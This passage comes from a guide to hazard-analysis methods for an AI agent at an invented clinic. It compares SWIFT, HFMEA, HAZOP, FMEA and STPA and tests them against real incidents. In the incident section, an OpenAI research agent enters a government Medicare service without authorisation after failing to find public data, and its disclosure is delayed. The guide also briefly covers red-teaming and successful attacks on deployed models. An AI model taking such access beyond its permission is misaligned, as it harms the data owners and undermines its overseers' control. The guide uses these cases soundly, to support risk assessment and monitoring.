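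These ratings are only one group's opinion. Two of the three risks the SWIFT group chose as most important were also on the HFMEA list, but the HFMEA group had not rated them as high risk. Some of the matching is also debatable. One of SWIFT's top three was that staff can't change an INR once they have entered it. The HFMEA group gave its highest rating to the lack of any way to edit incorrect information in the record. Potts and colleagues list this HFMEA hazard as having no match in SWIFT, but another reader might have called it a partial match.

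### Estimating how many hazards both groups missed

Biologists have a way of estimating how many fish live in a lake without catching them all. They catch 100 fish, mark them and put them back. If 20 of the next 100 fish they catch have marks, then about a fifth of all the fish in the lake have marks, so there are about 500. This is called capture-recapture. Potts and colleagues applied it to the two lists of risks, using a version that Chapman published in 1951 with a correction for small numbers:

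N ≈ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two catches, m is the number that appear in both, and N is the estimated total. With partial matches counted as half, the overlap is 17 + 5.5 = 22.5 from SWIFT's side and 16 + 7 = 23 from HFMEA's. The average is 22.75, which gives

N ≈ (73 × 62) / (22.75 + 1) − 1 ≈ 190.

The SWIFT group found 61 of the estimated 190 risks (32 per cent), and the HFMEA group found 72 (38 per cent). Together they found about 110 different risks (58 per cent), leaving about 80 that neither group mentioned.

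The estimate depends heavily on how the partial matches are counted. If none of them count, the overlap falls to 16.5, the total rises to about 258, and the two workshops together found 45 per cent. If they all count as full matches, the total is about 150 and the workshops found 69 per cent.

The formula also assumes that the two catches are independent, which they were not. The facilitators had already heard the SWIFT group's answers when they ran the HFMEA session, and could have unintentionally steered it towards the same risks. Both groups also used the same diagram, which directed them to the same parts of the work. Both effects would increase the overlap and so lower the estimated total. If five of the matches arose only from these effects, the overlap without them would have been 17.75 and the estimate about 240.

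Some hazards are also easier to think of than others, which has a similar effect. Suppose a service has 50 obvious hazards and 50 obscure ones, and any one workshop has a 60 per cent chance of finding each obvious hazard and a 10 per cent chance of finding each obscure one. Two workshops would find 35 hazards each on average, and their lists would share about 18.5, mostly obvious ones. The formula would then put the total at about 65, so the estimate would leave out a third of the hazards.

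Two other effects could have made the estimate of 190 too high. The groups may have found different hazards because their methods differed, and the researchers may have missed some matches because the wording was different. The first effect was probably small, since both groups discussed the same steps in a similar way. Overall, 190 is more likely to be too low than too high.

It also covers only hazards that at least one of the groups had some chance of finding. It therefore leaves out hazards outside the diagram and hazards that no participant could conceive of.

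### What neither group found

Potts and colleagues could check for such gaps because people had been studying the service's safety for years. They had investigations of past incidents, interviews with staff, observations of the work and minutes of the board that oversaw clinical quality. They compared this evidence with the SWIFT and HFMEA lists, without counting matches, and found even less agreement than between the two lists.

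The incident investigations and observations had identified communication with other health services, particularly general practitioners, as a key problem. Both workshops largely missed it because their diagram covered only the service itself.

Earlier work had also shown that patients' understanding of their treatment was central to safety. Someone in the HFMEA group raised this, but the group put it aside because it didn't fit the structure, and the SWIFT group never recorded it. The HFMEA list included only one narrow part of the problem, failing to make sure that a patient understands a new dose.

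The board had spent considerable time on the choice of coagulometer, the machine that measures clotting, and on how to check its accuracy. It had also discussed whether the rooms were suitable. Neither subject featured much in the workshops. Although the clinics take blood samples, neither group mentioned hygiene or needle injuries. Neither group mentioned that the electronic record might differ from the paper record patients carry.

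A discussion that follows the steps of a process can easily miss a machine or a room, because neither is a step. Potts and colleagues suggest starting from the functions a service must fulfil. At the invented clinic, a team following the steps would ask what happens if the agent fails to flag a message. If the team started from the function of getting help to every patient with an urgent problem, it would also ask about people who can't describe their symptoms in writing. SWIFT's usual categories include equipment malfunction, so they might also have helped the London group, but nobody has tested this.

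### The method or the people

The London trial changed both the method and the people, so either could explain why the lists differed. Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, kept the method the same. Two teams from hospitals in the same NHS trust each carried out an FMEA on the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that can damage the kidneys if the dose is too high. Each team had at least one senior doctor, nurse and pharmacist, and both described the process in much the same way.

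Each team identified 50 failures, but only 17 were common to both. Shebl reports a 17 per cent overlap, dividing 17 by the 100 entries on the two lists, but those entries count each shared failure twice. By the measure used in the London trial, each team found 34 per cent of the failures the other found, which lies between the 32 and 37 per cent for SWIFT and HFMEA. Chapman's formula gives a total of about 144 failures, of which each team found 35 per cent and the two together found 58 per cent.

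The close match between these figures and those from London is partly a coincidence. Still, two teams using the same method disagreed about as much as two teams using different methods, so the poor overlap in the London trial is weak evidence against SWIFT in particular. The overlap may reflect what any five or ten people happen to think of in an afternoon more than the method they use.

The antibiotic teams agreed even less about priorities. For the 17 failures that both teams found, the risk priority numbers added up to 1,165 in one team and 4,518 in the other. No failure appeared in both teams' top five. If the trust had acted on every failure that scored 168 or more, it would have dealt with 3 on one team's list and 34 on the other's. Only nine of the teams' 65 recommendations were common to both.

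Team membership probably explains some of this. The team with a laboratory manager made laboratory analysis a separate step, while the team with four pharmacists included two separate pharmacy reviews. But people also disagree within a single team. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a UK radiotherapy centre individually scored 34 failure modes on ten-point scales. For half of them, the scores for severity, occurrence or detectability differed by more than 5 points. When the staff met to agree on the scores, they also removed two failure modes and added four.

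Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the antibiotic teams' lists with three years of incident reports from the same trust. Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of kinds the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine involved doses that patients never received. Neither team had thought of this kind of failure, although it was the one most commonly reported in their own trust.

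But incident reports are an incomplete standard. *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety* describes a study in which observers watched 211 operations. Per 100 cases, they recorded 65 departures from normal practice, compared with 7 on staff's handwritten cards and 1 in the electronic reporting system. A log that includes everything in the incident database may still miss most of what goes wrong.

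### What a second workshop adds

If one workshop finds about a third of the hazards, an organisation might consider holding more of them with different people. Suppose that each workshop has a chance p of finding any given hazard. The chance that one workshop misses it is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent workshops all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The share of hazards that at least one of them finds is therefore

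1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The London workshops found 32 and 38 per cent of the estimated total, so p = 0.35 is a reasonable value. The middle column of the table uses this value for every hazard. The right-hand column uses the earlier example, in which half the hazards are obvious and half are obscure, and one workshop also finds 35 per cent of them on average.

| Number of workshops | Every hazard has a 35% chance | Half have a 60% chance, half 10% |
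|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 58% | 52% |
| 3 | 73% | 60% |
| 5 | 88% | 70% |

The formula assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find, every workshop is equally good, and no workshop influences another. The right-hand column shows what happens when only the first assumption fails. After five workshops, the teams have found nearly all the obvious hazards but only about 41 per cent of the obscure ones. Shared habits would further reduce the gain from extra workshops. For example, if all the teams use the same incomplete description of the system, more workshops won't reveal what it leaves out.

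Even so, a second workshop is usually worth considering where people could die. Under the simple assumptions, it adds 23 percentage points to the share of hazards found, while a fifth adds only 6. The second team should have different people and, if possible, a different description of the work. By the third or fourth workshop, the time might be better spent watching the work or reading old complaints, which can reveal hazards that workshops tend to miss.

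### Whether speed makes up for what SWIFT misses

The London trial partly answers Card's complaint, in *A new way to figure out what went wrong*, that FMEA's extra time had no proven benefit. HFMEA took about three times as long as SWIFT and found 11 more risks. It also found 12 high-priority risks that SWIFT had missed or only partly found. SWIFT found about 30 risks per hour of discussion and HFMEA about 13, although HFMEA's time included some scoring.

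The repeated-workshop formula makes Card's case look stronger than he made it himself. Three two-hour SWIFT sessions with five people each would use about the same staff time as one HFMEA. With p = 0.32, they would find 1 − 0.68³, or 69 per cent, of the hazards, compared with 38 per cent for the single HFMEA. But that figure holds only if SWIFT misses hazards at random. There is slight evidence, from small numbers in the London trial, that it tends to miss the serious ones, in which case further sessions would keep missing many of them. Three sessions would also need 15 suitable people, and the London service had only enough for two groups of five.

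Potts and colleagues concluded that SWIFT appeared less effective than HFMEA for analysing clinical processes, but could still be useful alongside another method. One of their reasons is questionable. According to the paper's text, only the HFMEA participants thought that their workshop had identified new hazards. But in the paper's table of questionnaire answers, all five SWIFT participants said that they had learned of new hazards, as did four of the five HFMEA participants. The text and the table agree that four people in the HFMEA group, but only one in the SWIFT group, said the workshop had changed their understanding of risk in their work. Without the original questionnaires, a reader can't tell whether the error about new hazards is in the text or the table, so the answers about new hazards shouldn't count for or against SWIFT.

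Four of the five participants in the SWIFT group named lack of time as a limitation of their two-hour session, but so did all five in the HFMEA group, who had spent most of the day on theirs.

People may also never get round to using a slow method. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* reports on a six-month trial in paediatric and adolescent hospital care, where staff proposed 19 topics for FMEA and completed 8. Seven of the others were not completed because the participants could not find the time. When people don't have time for a thorough workshop, a quick one that finds a third of the hazards is more useful.

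The surgical study's 102 risks seem to show that SWIFT can find much more than it did in London, but its groups worked with a customised what-if checklist. *Promoting patient safety through prospective risk identification* reports that these groups, totalling 20 clinical and administrative staff and risk experts, made 95 recommendations. They attributed 21 per cent of the estimated risk to staffing and organisation, 19 per cent to devices and equipment, and 12 per cent to the assessment of patients before admission. The London groups, who worked from a diagram of tasks, had largely overlooked their own equipment.

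However, the study had four times as many participants as the London SWIFT workshop and covered a much larger process. It also had no second group for comparison, so we can't use overlap to estimate what it missed. If the groups had found only a third of all the risks, and the risks they missed were just as serious on average, the top 20 recommendations would cover about 25 per cent of the total risk instead of 75.

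A study in Israel suggests that the right prompts may matter more than the number of hours or people. Kobo-Greenhut, Sharlin and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic prediction of failure modes in healthcare*, looked at how a large hospital's emergency imaging unit checks that it has the right patient. Seven people spent 63 working hours in total on an FMEA and found 15 hazards. A quality engineer who had not seen their results then went through each step with four prompts: doing too much, doing too little, carrying out a correct idea wrongly, and starting from a wrong or missing idea. This took 21 working hours, including checks by two members of the FMEA team, and produced 32 hazards. These included all 15 from the FMEA and five high-risk hazards that the seven people had missed.

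The inventors of the prompts ran this study, which covered only one process. They describe the list of 32 hazards as complete, but their only evidence is that the FMEA found no others. Chapman's formula would also give a total of 32, since every hazard on the shorter list was on the longer one, but this estimate would be too low if both methods missed the same obscure hazards. Still, the result supports the SWIFT practice of following a brainstorm with prepared prompts. A leader who has time for only one workshop might gain more from good prompts than from an extra hour of open discussion.

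### Checking the clinic's own study

Nobody seems to have published an equivalent trial on an AI system, with two matched groups and a count of the hazards each found. The one-third figure comes from hospitals, where the staff knew the work well. People who have used an AI agent for only a few months have seen fewer of its failures, so they might find a smaller share. But a narrow deployment with few tools might have fewer hazards to find.

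Without running a full second workshop, the invented clinic can roughly estimate how many of the hazards its own workshop finds. Before the joint brainstorm on urgent messages, the leader could put half the team in another room and have each half write its own what-if questions for 20 minutes. Suppose one half writes 24, the other writes 20, and 8 are common to both. Chapman's formula puts the total at (25 × 21) / 9 − 1, or about 57 questions, of which the two halves have found 36. That would be a good reason to continue the brainstorm and invite other people to a second session.

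The clinic has only one nurse, and the half without her will miss hazards that she would mention at once. This reduces the overlap between the two lists and makes the estimate of total hazards too high. Both halves also work from the same description of the system, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The leader can't tell which effect is larger, so the estimate is useful mainly as a warning when the two lists have little in common.

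Once the agent is in use, the clinic can also compare each incident with the original log from the workshop. If patients complain about ten different problems in the first year and only six had a row in it, the workshop missed four problems that were common enough to be noticed within a year. The manager should keep a dated copy of the original log, because staff will add new problems to the current one, and after a few months nobody will remember which rows came from the workshop.

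## Which new kinds of failure it can and cannot reveal

Comparing two teams' lists can't show how many failures nobody in either room could have named. A novel failure mode is one with no precedent that the workshop's participants know of, so whether a failure counts as novel depends on who takes part. SWIFT deals very differently with three cases, which the invented clinic can illustrate:

- **A known failure in a new place.** The agent sends one Mrs Evans's appointment details to another Mrs Evans. Receptionists made the same mistake with paper letters.
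- **A new combination of known parts.** The local hospital starts using its own AI agent to ask the clinic for blood tests. The clinic's agent politely acknowledges each request, and the hospital's agent takes the acknowledgement to mean that somebody has booked the test. Both agents do what their owners intended, and the patient never gets a test.
- **A behaviour nobody present can conceive.** Any example has to come from the past, because somebody has to have thought of it. A team studying a clinic's booking software in 2005 would hardly have asked whether a patient could talk the program out of its rules. Today that question is in the clinic's log.

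### Why SWIFT copes with some and not others

SWIFT is well suited to finding known failures in new places. The UK Ministry of Defence expects participants to draw on their experience or extrapolate from it, so one receptionist who remembers the misdirected letters is enough to identify the risk. If she doesn't mention them, a checklist prompt based on past incidents gives the team another chance to spot it.

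However, a failure can be familiar in one field and new to a team from another. Macrae's scheme of risk sources, developed from a self-driving car crash, had no category for bias until he interviewed people in healthcare, where bias was a prominent concern. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, say that many health systems lack the expertise and information to fully anticipate the risks of clinical AI tools. Their white paper draws on discussions with health system leaders and other experts, not a survey, so "many" is an impression. A clinic can partly make up for missing expertise by inviting someone who has already used a similar agent.

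SWIFT finds new combinations less reliably because several facts have to come up in the same conversation. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that somebody in the workshop knows how the clinic's agent answers the hospital, a 60 per cent chance that somebody knows how the hospital's agent treats the answer, and a 30 per cent chance that anyone connects the two facts if both are available. The team's chance of finding the missing blood test is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3, or about 11 per cent. If nobody from the hospital attends, the chance may be close to zero.

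The number of possible combinations also grows quickly. The clinic's description of its deployment has nine items, which form 36 pairs and 84 groups of three. At two minutes each, the pairs would take 72 minutes and the groups of three almost three hours. A team could cover every pair, but SWIFT's categories don't require this. STPA examines interactions more systematically.

Repeating a workshop helps when the team has a small chance of finding a hazard. Five independent workshops that each have a 2 per cent chance have a combined chance of almost 10 per cent. But if nobody present can conceive of a behaviour, the chance that anyone asks about it is zero, however many workshops the clinic holds with the same people. A leader who suspects that a team has a blind spot should therefore change the people before adding sessions, though even that may not help if nobody anywhere has seen the behaviour.

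This limit follows almost by definition, so it says nothing about how many such failures an AI deployment has.

### What makes AI harder

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, the April 2026 paper by Ziosi and colleagues, gives several reasons to expect unfamiliar failures from AI. It sorts the unsolved problems in risk management, from planning to mitigation, into three groups: those that lack scientific or technical consensus, those where AI doesn't fit established methods, and those where people agree on what to do but don't do it well. It puts unknown risks, complex interactions and events without precedent in the second group, which suggests that using SWIFT more carefully would not be enough to reveal such failures.

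The paper proposes no solutions. It concerns the most capable general-purpose systems, mainly from the developer's perspective. A clinic that uses a model for a few narrow tasks has an easier problem, but several of the difficulties still apply.

One new source of failure is general-purpose use. If a patient asks the clinic's agent to translate a letter or suggest a diet, it may well try, even though nobody at the clinic planned for either. Ziosi and colleagues consider methods for anticipating misuse immature, partly because a system's abilities depend on its context, instructions and connected tools. Joyce and colleagues want the people who deploy a general-purpose tool to define its range of uses and assess safety across that range. This gives a SWIFT team a manageable scope, but patients won't know its limits.

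People may also discover what a model can do only after its release. According to Ziosi and colleagues, testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will. When the supplier's engineer says the agent can't do something, the recorder should write that it has not done so in tests and describe the test conditions.

Behaviour also changes with context. Ziosi and colleagues note that small differences in instructions can change test results, and that language models tend to be less safe in languages with little training data. Even identical requests can produce different answers. Market Business News' *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* describes a Mount Sinai-led experiment in which 20 models chose between harmful and safe actions in 601 prepared cases. In 80.4 per cent of the groups of ten identical runs, all ten answers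 fell into the same category. Some of the other groups included both safe and potentially harmful answers. The study did not estimate the risk from systems used in actual clinics, but it shows why a SWIFT team asking "What would the agent reply?" shouldn't rely on one remembered test.

Some harm builds up over many conversations, and a what-if question about one reply would not describe it. Ziosi and colleagues cite the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. The teenager's conversations with ChatGPT showed that it had given harmful advice over several months, in many separate chats.

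Interaction between agents adds to the difficulty because most assessments examine one model on its own. Ziosi and colleagues describe tests with several agents as underdeveloped. In the blood-test example, each supplier could test its own agent thoroughly but never test it with the other supplier's agent.

Finally, a SWIFT team may think of a hazard but overestimate the safeguard against it, because many AI safeguards have no track record. Engineers in older industries have long experience of how their safeguards fail, but according to Ziosi and colleagues, some AI controls have never had sustained use in real conditions. They mention a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on seven companies' deployed models.

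Incident databases can't make up for all this because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, they depend on voluntary reports and are therefore unrepresentative. Joyce and colleagues explain that hospitals may under-report AI errors in particular, because patients often can't see that an AI tool was involved and so don't mention it in their complaints, and staff may attribute the problem to something else.

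### Testing the claim on real incidents

A recent hospital incident is an example of a known kind of failure in a new setting. According to WMAR's *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,000+ patients after data sent to AI tool* (2026), a worker at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore uploaded a spreadsheet to a public AI tool that the hospital had not approved. The spreadsheet contained information about some 3,182 patients, which may have included their names, record numbers and medications. The hospital discovered the upload the same day, 21 September 2026.

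The category for leaked data would have prompted the question "What if somebody puts a list of patients into a website we haven't approved?" To ask it, the team would only have needed to know that staff might use public AI tools for office work, which a frontline colleague could probably have told them. The study's scope would have been a bigger obstacle, because a SWIFT study of a hospital-approved AI system could easily have excluded this tool, which was not part of the deployment. A study of how staff handle patient data would have included it.

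**An AI agent in a government portal.** The second incident looks different to each of the two organisations involved. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was supposed to use public statistics to research spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*. When it could not get the data it was looking for, it entered a Medicare statistics service without authorisation and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that this was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient-level records.

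For Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, this was close to a known failure. The category for outside interference would have prompted the team to ask "What if an outsider gets into the statistics service?", a question that requires no knowledge of AI. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later called the breach "not super-sophisticated", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

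For OpenAI, it was more like a new combination of an ordinary research task, an agent with few safeguards and a vulnerable website. The category for actions beyond permission could have prompted the question "What if the agent can't find a figure in public sources and takes it from a private one?" To take that question seriously, the team would have had to know that the agent might keep trying after a refusal. OpenAI was better placed to learn this than an outside organisation because it could study its own agents' behaviour.

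The category for emergency operations would have prompted a different question, about who should find out and how quickly. OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, but took another 29 days to email Services Australia. The agency's security team saw the message about 36 hours later, in an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. The Prime Minister's office was not among those informed until nine days after the email. Kwon said that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and referred to the "novelty" of the situation. He also agreed that without the email the breach "might not have been discovered". Both organisations could have planned who should tell whom without foreseeing how an agent would get in.

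Some incidents can't yet count for or against SWIFT because their causes are still disputed. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟* (2026), an Arabic-language article on medical AI in the courts, discusses TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In 2021 its maker, Acclarent, announced that it had added AI to help recognise anatomy and suggest a path for the instrument. Two patients who had strokes after operations in 2022 and 2023 sued. Acclarent denies the allegations, and its owner says there is no evidence linking the AI to the injuries. A court ruling in September 2026 concerned the disclosure of documents and did not settle what caused the strokes.

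If the AI contributed, this would be a new combination of an established navigation system and an added function. The category for equipment faults would have prompted "What if the on-screen position differs from the instrument's real position?" The team would have had to know how the new function used the tracking data and how much surgeons relied on the display. But the cause might lie in the tracking, the set-up or something else, so nobody can say whether that question would have led to a useful safeguard.

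None of these cases clearly involves a behaviour that nobody could have imagined beforehand, but this doesn't show that such behaviour is rare. People may fail to recognise or report an incident unlike anything they know, and once it has been reported, readers can easily imagine it happening again.

### The danger of hindsight

It is much easier to write the right question after reading about the incident. iTnews' *Services Australia refines public data to guide external AI use* describes the agency's automation and AI strategy for 2025–27, which dealt with how outside AI tools used its public information. The agency was adjusting how it managed and presented information. Concern about AI tools misreading a web page is very different from concern about one entering a private system, although the strategy can look like a missed warning after the portal breach.

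A workshop would also have produced many other questions. If the breach had been in one of 200 rows, the team would have had to recognise its importance as well as think of it. A team confident in the portal's security might have listed that security as an adequate safeguard and moved on.

A fairer test would use people who have never heard of the incident. An organiser could give them a description of the system from before the incident, run an ordinary SWIFT session, and then check whether the log contained the failure and a recommendation that would have helped. The assessments of the three cases above were made with hindsight, so they show which questions a category could prompt, but not how often real teams would ask them.

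### Asking about effects instead of causes

A team can ask "What if the agent acts outside its permission?" and work out the consequences without knowing why the agent would do so. SWIFT already allows this through its category for unexplained upsets. The approach works best when a system has only a few ways to affect the world. The clinic's agent has three. The safeguards in this table are possible additions.

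| What the agent can do | Effect to ask about | Safeguard that doesn't depend on the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Send a reply | A patient having a heart attack gets a reassuring answer | The messaging software adds the emergency number to every reply |
| Create an appointment | False bookings fill the next month | The appointment software stops the agent after 60 bookings in a day and alerts a receptionist |
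| Flag a message | No flags reach the nurse all morning | A separate timer alerts the manager if there have been none by noon |

The timer would work whether the silence came from a new model version, a broken connection or a behaviour that nobody has seen before. It would produce few false alarms. If an average of four urgent messages arrive each morning, independently of each other, the probability of a morning without any is e⁻⁴, or about 1.8 per cent, which means roughly one false alarm in 55 working days. However, the timer would not detect an agent that flags only half of the urgent messages.

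If the team leaves out the cause, it has little basis for estimating likelihood, and it can limit the damage more easily than it can prevent the event. It also can't tell whether two safeguards would fail together. Suppose the clinic adds a second AI model to check for urgent messages, and each model misses 5 per cent of them. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.25 per cent, or about 5 of the year's 2,080 urgent messages. If they always miss the same messages, both miss 104. To choose between these figures, the team would need to know something about why the models make mistakes.

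The effect also has to be specific. "Acts outside its permission" could mean revealing an address or booking an unwanted appointment, which need different safeguards. A list based on intended actions can be incomplete. If OpenAI's team had listed only what its research agent was supposed to do, the list would have included reading public statistics but not entering a private system. A list of single actions also misses harm that develops over many replies that each look acceptable.

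Asking about effects therefore protects the clinic from some causes that nobody can foresee, as long as the team can name the resulting harm. It is most useful where something outside the model can limit what the agent does.

### Finding what nobody asked about

For the rest, people have to observe what the system does. Testing can reveal behaviour that nobody anticipated, especially when the tests use real cases. Macrae's interviewees described "shadow" operation, in which an AI system reads medical scans in the background for a long period, separately from patients' care. The clinic could run its agent on the previous month's 8,000 messages without sending the replies, if it has permission to use the messages.

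A fault that affects 1 message in 2,000 would have a 98 per cent chance of occurring at least once in that test, but one that affects 1 in 20,000 would have only a 33 per cent chance. Somebody would also have to read the replies and recognise the problem. The test couldn't show how patients would react, because no patient would receive a reply.

Repeating a test matters too. If the agent gives a dangerous answer to a particular message one time in ten, a single test has a 90 per cent chance of missing it. The IT worker would have to send the message 29 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the dangerous answer at least once.

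**Red-teaming**, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, can uncover behaviour that its designers didn't expect. Ziosi and colleagues warn that it depends on the testers' skill, often lacks rigour and regularly misses failures before release. Testers have to think of things to try, so they can share a SWIFT team's blind spots. But they also see how the system responds, and a strange response may suggest a question that a SWIFT team wouldn't have asked.

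**Staged release** limits the harm from faults the tests missed. Suppose a fault affects 1 message in 400 and the clinic takes ten working days to notice it after the first case. If the agent handles all 400 messages a day, about ten more patients are affected in that time. If it handles only 40, about one is. But at the lower volume, the first case takes an average of ten working days to appear instead of one, so a first week with no cases isn't enough reason to expand the release.

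**Monitoring** has to continue after the full release. One clinician told Macrae that hospitals should keep auditing 10 per cent of images. If the clinic checked the same share of its replies, a receptionist would read about 196 a week instead of 20. If one urgent message were missed each week, the clinic would then have a better than even chance of finding an example within seven weeks, compared with more than a year at the current rate. A technology developer warned Macrae that neural networks can be highly confident and wrong, so the sample should be random. Checking only the replies the agent seems unsure about would miss those mistakes.

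Joyce and colleagues recommend setting safety thresholds before a tool goes into use and planning how to pause it and do the work another way. Weightmans' *When AI Comes To The Coroner's Court* (2026) reports that the UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare also supports continuous monitoring, partly because AI systems can change over time. The law firm adds that healthcare providers may need to show which version of a product was in use when something went wrong.

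Good records also let people find a failure long after it happened, once they know what to look for. OpenAI found the Medicare incident through a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. It has since told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and said it was spending over US$500,000 a day reviewing its data. The clinic has far less to search, but it can search only if it keeps a record of the agent's messages and actions.

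**Incident reports** let organisations learn from each other's unexpected failures. *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026) reports that healthcare providers can now report AI-related risks through the network run by ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents. Within a hospital, a small change to the ordinary reporting form may help. Duke Health, a health system in North Carolina, has added an AI flag to its form, so that a clinical reviewer responsible for AI joins the investigation of flagged incidents. Duke also keeps a separate record of AI concerns that don't count as safety events, such as a tool that fits badly with how staff work.

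The clinic's leader can turn each relevant report into a checklist prompt for the next SWIFT session. For example, if another practice finds that two agents have been acknowledging each other's requests while patients wait for blood tests, the clinic's team can ask about that failure without having to think of it themselves.

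## How it compares with HAZOP, FMEA and STPA

HAZOP, FMEA and STPA teams examine a system piece by piece, so they take longer than a SWIFT team but find some problems it is likely to overlook. One function of the invented clinic's system, flagging urgent messages to the nurse, illustrates the differences. The clinic's SWIFT team already knows that the agent could miss an urgent message, that the supplier could change the model without notice, and that a flag could arrive after the nurse has gone home.

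### HAZOP

A HAZOP team applies its guidewords to one element of the system at a time. Koessler and Schuett describe how the team uses a worksheet to record the causes and effects of each deviation from the design intent. The element here is the flag on its way from the agent to the nurse's screen. The design intent is that each urgent message produces one flag within a minute, and that the flag shows the nurse the whole message and the right patient's name.

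| Guideword | What happens to the flag | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No | The agent doesn't raise one | Nobody at the clinic knows that the patient wrote |
| More | The agent raises 80 in a day | The nurse reaches the urgent messages too late |
| Late | It arrives after five | Nobody sees it until the next working day |
| Part of | It shows only the first two lines of the message | The nurse doesn't see the chest pain in the last line |
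| As well as | The agent raises it and also sends a routine reply | The patient feels reassured and ignores the nurse's call |
| Other than | It shows the details of another patient with the same name | The nurse telephones the wrong person |
| Reverse | The nurse clears it by mistake, and the message goes back to the agent | The agent answers the message as routine |

The team also tries "less" and "early", which add nothing here. The first three rows resemble questions that a SWIFT team would ask anyway. The other four are not in the clinic's SWIFT log, although somebody could have thought of them in a SWIFT session. A HAZOP team considers "part of" even if nobody has wondered how much of a message fits on the nurse's screen.

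Suppose the team examines three elements: the agent recognising the message, the flag reaching the nurse, and the nurse acting on it. If each element has four properties, such as timing and content, and the team applies nine guidewords to each property, there are 3 × 4 × 9 = 108 combinations. If half of them make sense and each takes five minutes, the workshop lasts four and a half hours and covers only one of the clinic's four sections. The clinic would also need a trained leader who stays out of the discussion.

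HAZOP works best where people agree on what should happen. The guide word "more" has a clear meaning for a pump that should move 500 litres a minute. It's harder to apply to the agent's judgement, because two doctors may disagree about whether a message is urgent. A HAZOP of the flag's path would therefore be more useful to the clinic than one of the agent's decision.

### FMEA

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) sets out FMEA in seven steps. The analysis team lists the functions of a system or the steps of a process, then identifies how each could fail. For each failure mode, it records the effect, the cause, and the controls that could detect the failure. It also scores severity, occurrence and detection, and multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number. Finally, it recommends actions, starting with the failure modes that have the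 highest numbers.

Their description gives a high detection score to failures that people are likely to detect, which would move those failures up the ranking. The invented scores below follow the usual scale, where 10 means very hard to detect.

| Step | Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the message | It reads "It's worse today" without the previous day's message about chest pain | 9 | 3 | 9 | 243 |
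| The agent judges the urgency | It treats an urgent message as routine | 9 | 6 | 9 | 486 |
| The software delivers the flag | The flag never reaches the screen | 9 | 2 | 7 | 126 |
| The nurse opens the message | She is on the telephone and forgets it | 9 | 4 | 7 | 252 |
| The nurse calls the patient | The clinic has an old number | 9 | 3 | 2 | 54 |

All five failures could delay help for somebody who is seriously ill, so they have the same severity. They differ mainly in how soon anyone would notice, and a SWIFT log sheet has no column for that. The nurse discovers an old telephone number at once, whereas a missed message may never be noticed. The clinic's log also leaves out the old number and the message that only makes sense beside an earlier one, because nobody went through the work in such small steps.

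The scores let the team compare possible changes. If an independent daily check made a missed message easier to detect, lowering its detection score from 9 to 3, the risk priority number for that failure would fall from 486 to 162. But the scores are only ranks, as in a risk matrix, and the team has to guess three of them instead of two. This helps explain why Shebl's two antibiotic teams disagreed so widely.

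An FMEA team also considers one failure at a time. It would list the agent missing a message in one row and the nurse no longer looking through unflagged messages in another, although the patient is harmed only when both happen. In the London trial, HFMEA also took three times as long as SWIFT.

### STPA

STPA analysts work out how the people and machines in charge of a system could allow a loss, such as a patient's death. They first list the losses they want to prevent, then the hazards, which in STPA are states of the system that would lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. Then they draw a diagram of who or what controls what. A controller can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. Arrows pointing down show its control actions, and arrows pointing up show the feedback it gets.

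At the clinic, the manager controls the agent through its written instructions. The agent has some control over the nurse, because its flags largely determine which messages she reads. For each control action, the analysts consider four ways it could be unsafe. The table does this for the agent's flag and for the manager's instruction to stop flagging coughs during a winter of colds.

| Type of unsafe control action | The agent flags a message | The manager tells the agent to stop flagging coughs |
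|---|---|---|
| Not provided | An urgent message gets no flag | Coughs produce 80 flags a day, and the manager does nothing about it |
| Provided, but causes a hazard | Flags on routine messages bury the urgent ones | The agent also stops flagging patients who cough up blood |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The flag arrives after the nurse has gone home | The rule takes effect before anyone has asked a receptionist to read those messages |
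| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The flag disappears when the nurse opens the message, before she has done anything | The rule still applies in spring, when whooping cough breaks out |

The clinic's SWIFT team would be most likely to miss something in the manager's column. SWIFT's categories encourage questions about mistakes and faults, but a sensible rule that stays in force after it is no longer needed is not a mistake or a fault. The last type applies only to actions that continue over time, so the team can skip it for an action such as sending a single reply.

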